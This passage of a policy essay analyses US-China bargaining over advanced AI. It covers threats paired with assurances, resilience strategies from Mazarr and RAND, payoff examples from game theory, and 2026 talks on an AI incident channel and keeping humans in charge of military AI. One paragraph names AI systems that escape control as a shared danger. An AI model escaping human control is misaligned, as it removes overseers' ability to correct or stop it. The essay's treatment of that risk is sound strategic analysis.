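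Intentions can also change faster than capabilities. A weak state that wants to dominate needs years to build chip factories and train researchers, and B can watch it do so. A strong state with modest aims could adopt the same goal as soon as it has a new president. But silence is not evidence that a state wants to dominate, and most silent states probably have nothing to declare. B should question the strong state more and gather better intelligence on it rather than threaten it.

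### Why a threat needs a promise

Schelling's point that a threat must come with an assurance matters especially when complying would weaken the target. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus examined this problem in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017). A state that gives up something valuable may fear that its rival will use the advantage to demand more. A believable promise to demand nothing more can make the original threat more effective. Pausing AI research is a concession of this kind, because A would fall behind and find B's next demand harder to resist.

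Suppose A gains 20 by continuing its project and loses 60 if B sabotages it. If B would carry out its threat half the time, defiance is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60, or −10. Compliance is worth 0 if B then leaves A alone, so A complies. But if A sees a 40 percent chance that B will sabotage it anyway, compliance is worth −24, and A does better to defy B. Making the threat more credible may not help, because even if B would punish defiance 70 percent of the time, defiance would be worth −22, which is still better than complying. If B instead persuades A that the risk after compliance is only 10 percent, compliance is worth −6, and A complies even if B would punish defiance only half the time.

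A can offer assurances too. In February 2026, Patell and Guest set out how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. It could also give Congress more say over the first use of force, though the wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

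Patell and Guest doubt that public promises would be enough, partly because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country benefited. They find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive government would have more to lose from this arrangement than a restrained one, so accepting it could be evidence of restraint.

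The forfeit would have to be larger than the gain from domination, which raises the power shift problem, and a country with powerful AI might be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge both problems and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement now. They also warn that some reassurances could cause alarm. For instance, if the Pentagon announced special oversight for secret AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have some.

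### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which doesn't rely on threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington could adopt the pledge as military doctrine. The two countries could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr doesn't expect the pledges to remove distrust, but thinks they would give the two governments a basis for further agreements.

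The rest of the plan depends less on trust. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI, including signs of accidents and misuse, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and wider society hard to cripple. It could disperse and defend data centers, strengthen cybersecurity, and practice running essential services with damaged systems. Mazarr compares this resilience to the protected nuclear forces that made a first strike unattractive in the Cold War.

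Mazarr recommends hiding parts of the AI industry to protect them, but he also wants each government to feel sure of what the other is doing. If both countries hide parts of their industries, each will find it harder to know what the other is doing. The plan also assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually. Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change leaders' calculations, and a pledge would then be under the greatest strain when it was most needed.

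Frelinger and Mueller presented RAND's AGI Rideout strategy in April 2026. They also draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. But they add the military task of developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders as many options as possible. The United States could do much of this without China's agreement, so the strategy is less vulnerable than Mazarr's to a broken promise.

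Resilience on B's side could also prevent an attack. In the first example of the decision rule, B attacks if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that A's bid is real. If B's defenses halved the loss it would suffer, the threshold would rise to 80 percent, just as it did when A protected its data centers. Resilience also protects against covert sabotage. Retaliation may not deter sabotage because, as Mueller notes in the RAND collection, the victim may not know whom to punish. Jackson (2026) also gives an economic reason for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, finding that even modest advantages in it could grow into a decisive competitive edge.

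But protection on this scale would take years, and nobody knows whether it would work against a superintelligence. A government that relied on it would also have no threat that could discourage a reckless project before it went wrong.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows why governments may struggle to keep such a peace. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same. For example, each might get 4 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 2 instead of 4.

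Root found that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI systems that escape control, could make cooperation possible. In the example, suppose each country's sabotage campaign also makes an accident more likely, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. If its rival is peaceful, a country now gets 3 by attacking and 4 by holding back. If its rival attacks, it gets −2 by attacking too and −1 by holding back. Both countries now prefer restraint, but only if they recognize the shared danger, so they have a practical reason to discuss it.

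### Asking before threatening

The United States and China have begun such talks. On September 20, 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency," as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

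The United States and China used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence." But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents." The difference is harmless here because both governments were describing the same talks, but it might not be harmless in a red line.

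The channel is for incidents, so a question about a speech would fit better in the dialogue. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent gave no start date for the incident channel and did not explain how it would handle alerts.

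Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved." Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but they did not discuss a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They missed an opportunity to settle what American officials mean when they promise to lead in superintelligence.

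A government can mislead in a private answer as easily as in a speech, so B should ask for details it can check. Almost any government would answer "no" to "Do you intend to dominate us?" It is more useful to ask "Who will use the new secure computing site, and may our experts visit it?" because B may later find that the answer was false, and a refusal is at least some evidence. B also gives up little by asking, and doing so doesn't commit it to any response.

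### American dominance, seen from Beijing

From Beijing's perspective, the American statements of autumn 2026 belong in the top left cell. Trump claimed a large lead and said that whoever wins AI wins, and the United States has the companies and chips to make a bid for dominance plausible. Beijing may also interpret company leaders' ambitions as national policy. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

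American conduct is mixed. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But the United States still licenses H200 chips for sale to China, has agreed to an incident channel and keeps meeting Chinese leaders. A state close to a strategic monopoly might do all three to buy time, but a state that only wanted to stay ahead would do them too.

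Beijing therefore has good reason to ask questions but not yet to issue a warning. It could ask about the purpose of Trump's order for secure AI computing facilities, and whether any government project aims to automate AI research. If Washington refused to discuss these questions and Chinese intelligence found such a project under exclusive state control, Beijing would be justified in issuing a warning about that project.

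### China's 2030 goal, seen from Washington

In its plan to become the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, China declares an ambition to lead but not to dominate, so Washington has less to clarify than Beijing does. China's capability is harder to place. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind," which would put China in the bottom row. But he was defending the administration's chip restrictions, which gave him a reason to stress the gap, and his warning about cyberattacks implies that Chinese models are already good enough to do damage. DeepSeek's R1, which surprised Washington in 2025, is another reason to be cautious about placing China there.

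A cautious American government might assume China is highly capable and still find no reason to threaten it. It could use the dialogue to ask whether the 2030 goal includes automated AI research for the military, and propose that both countries report serious accidents in that research.

The State Council published the goal in 2017 and has not changed its wording since. If Washington based its threats on words, it would have had to respond that year, when China's AI industry was much weaker, and would have had no new reason to act as China caught up. Washington has to watch China's chips, models and laboratories to know when the danger has grown.
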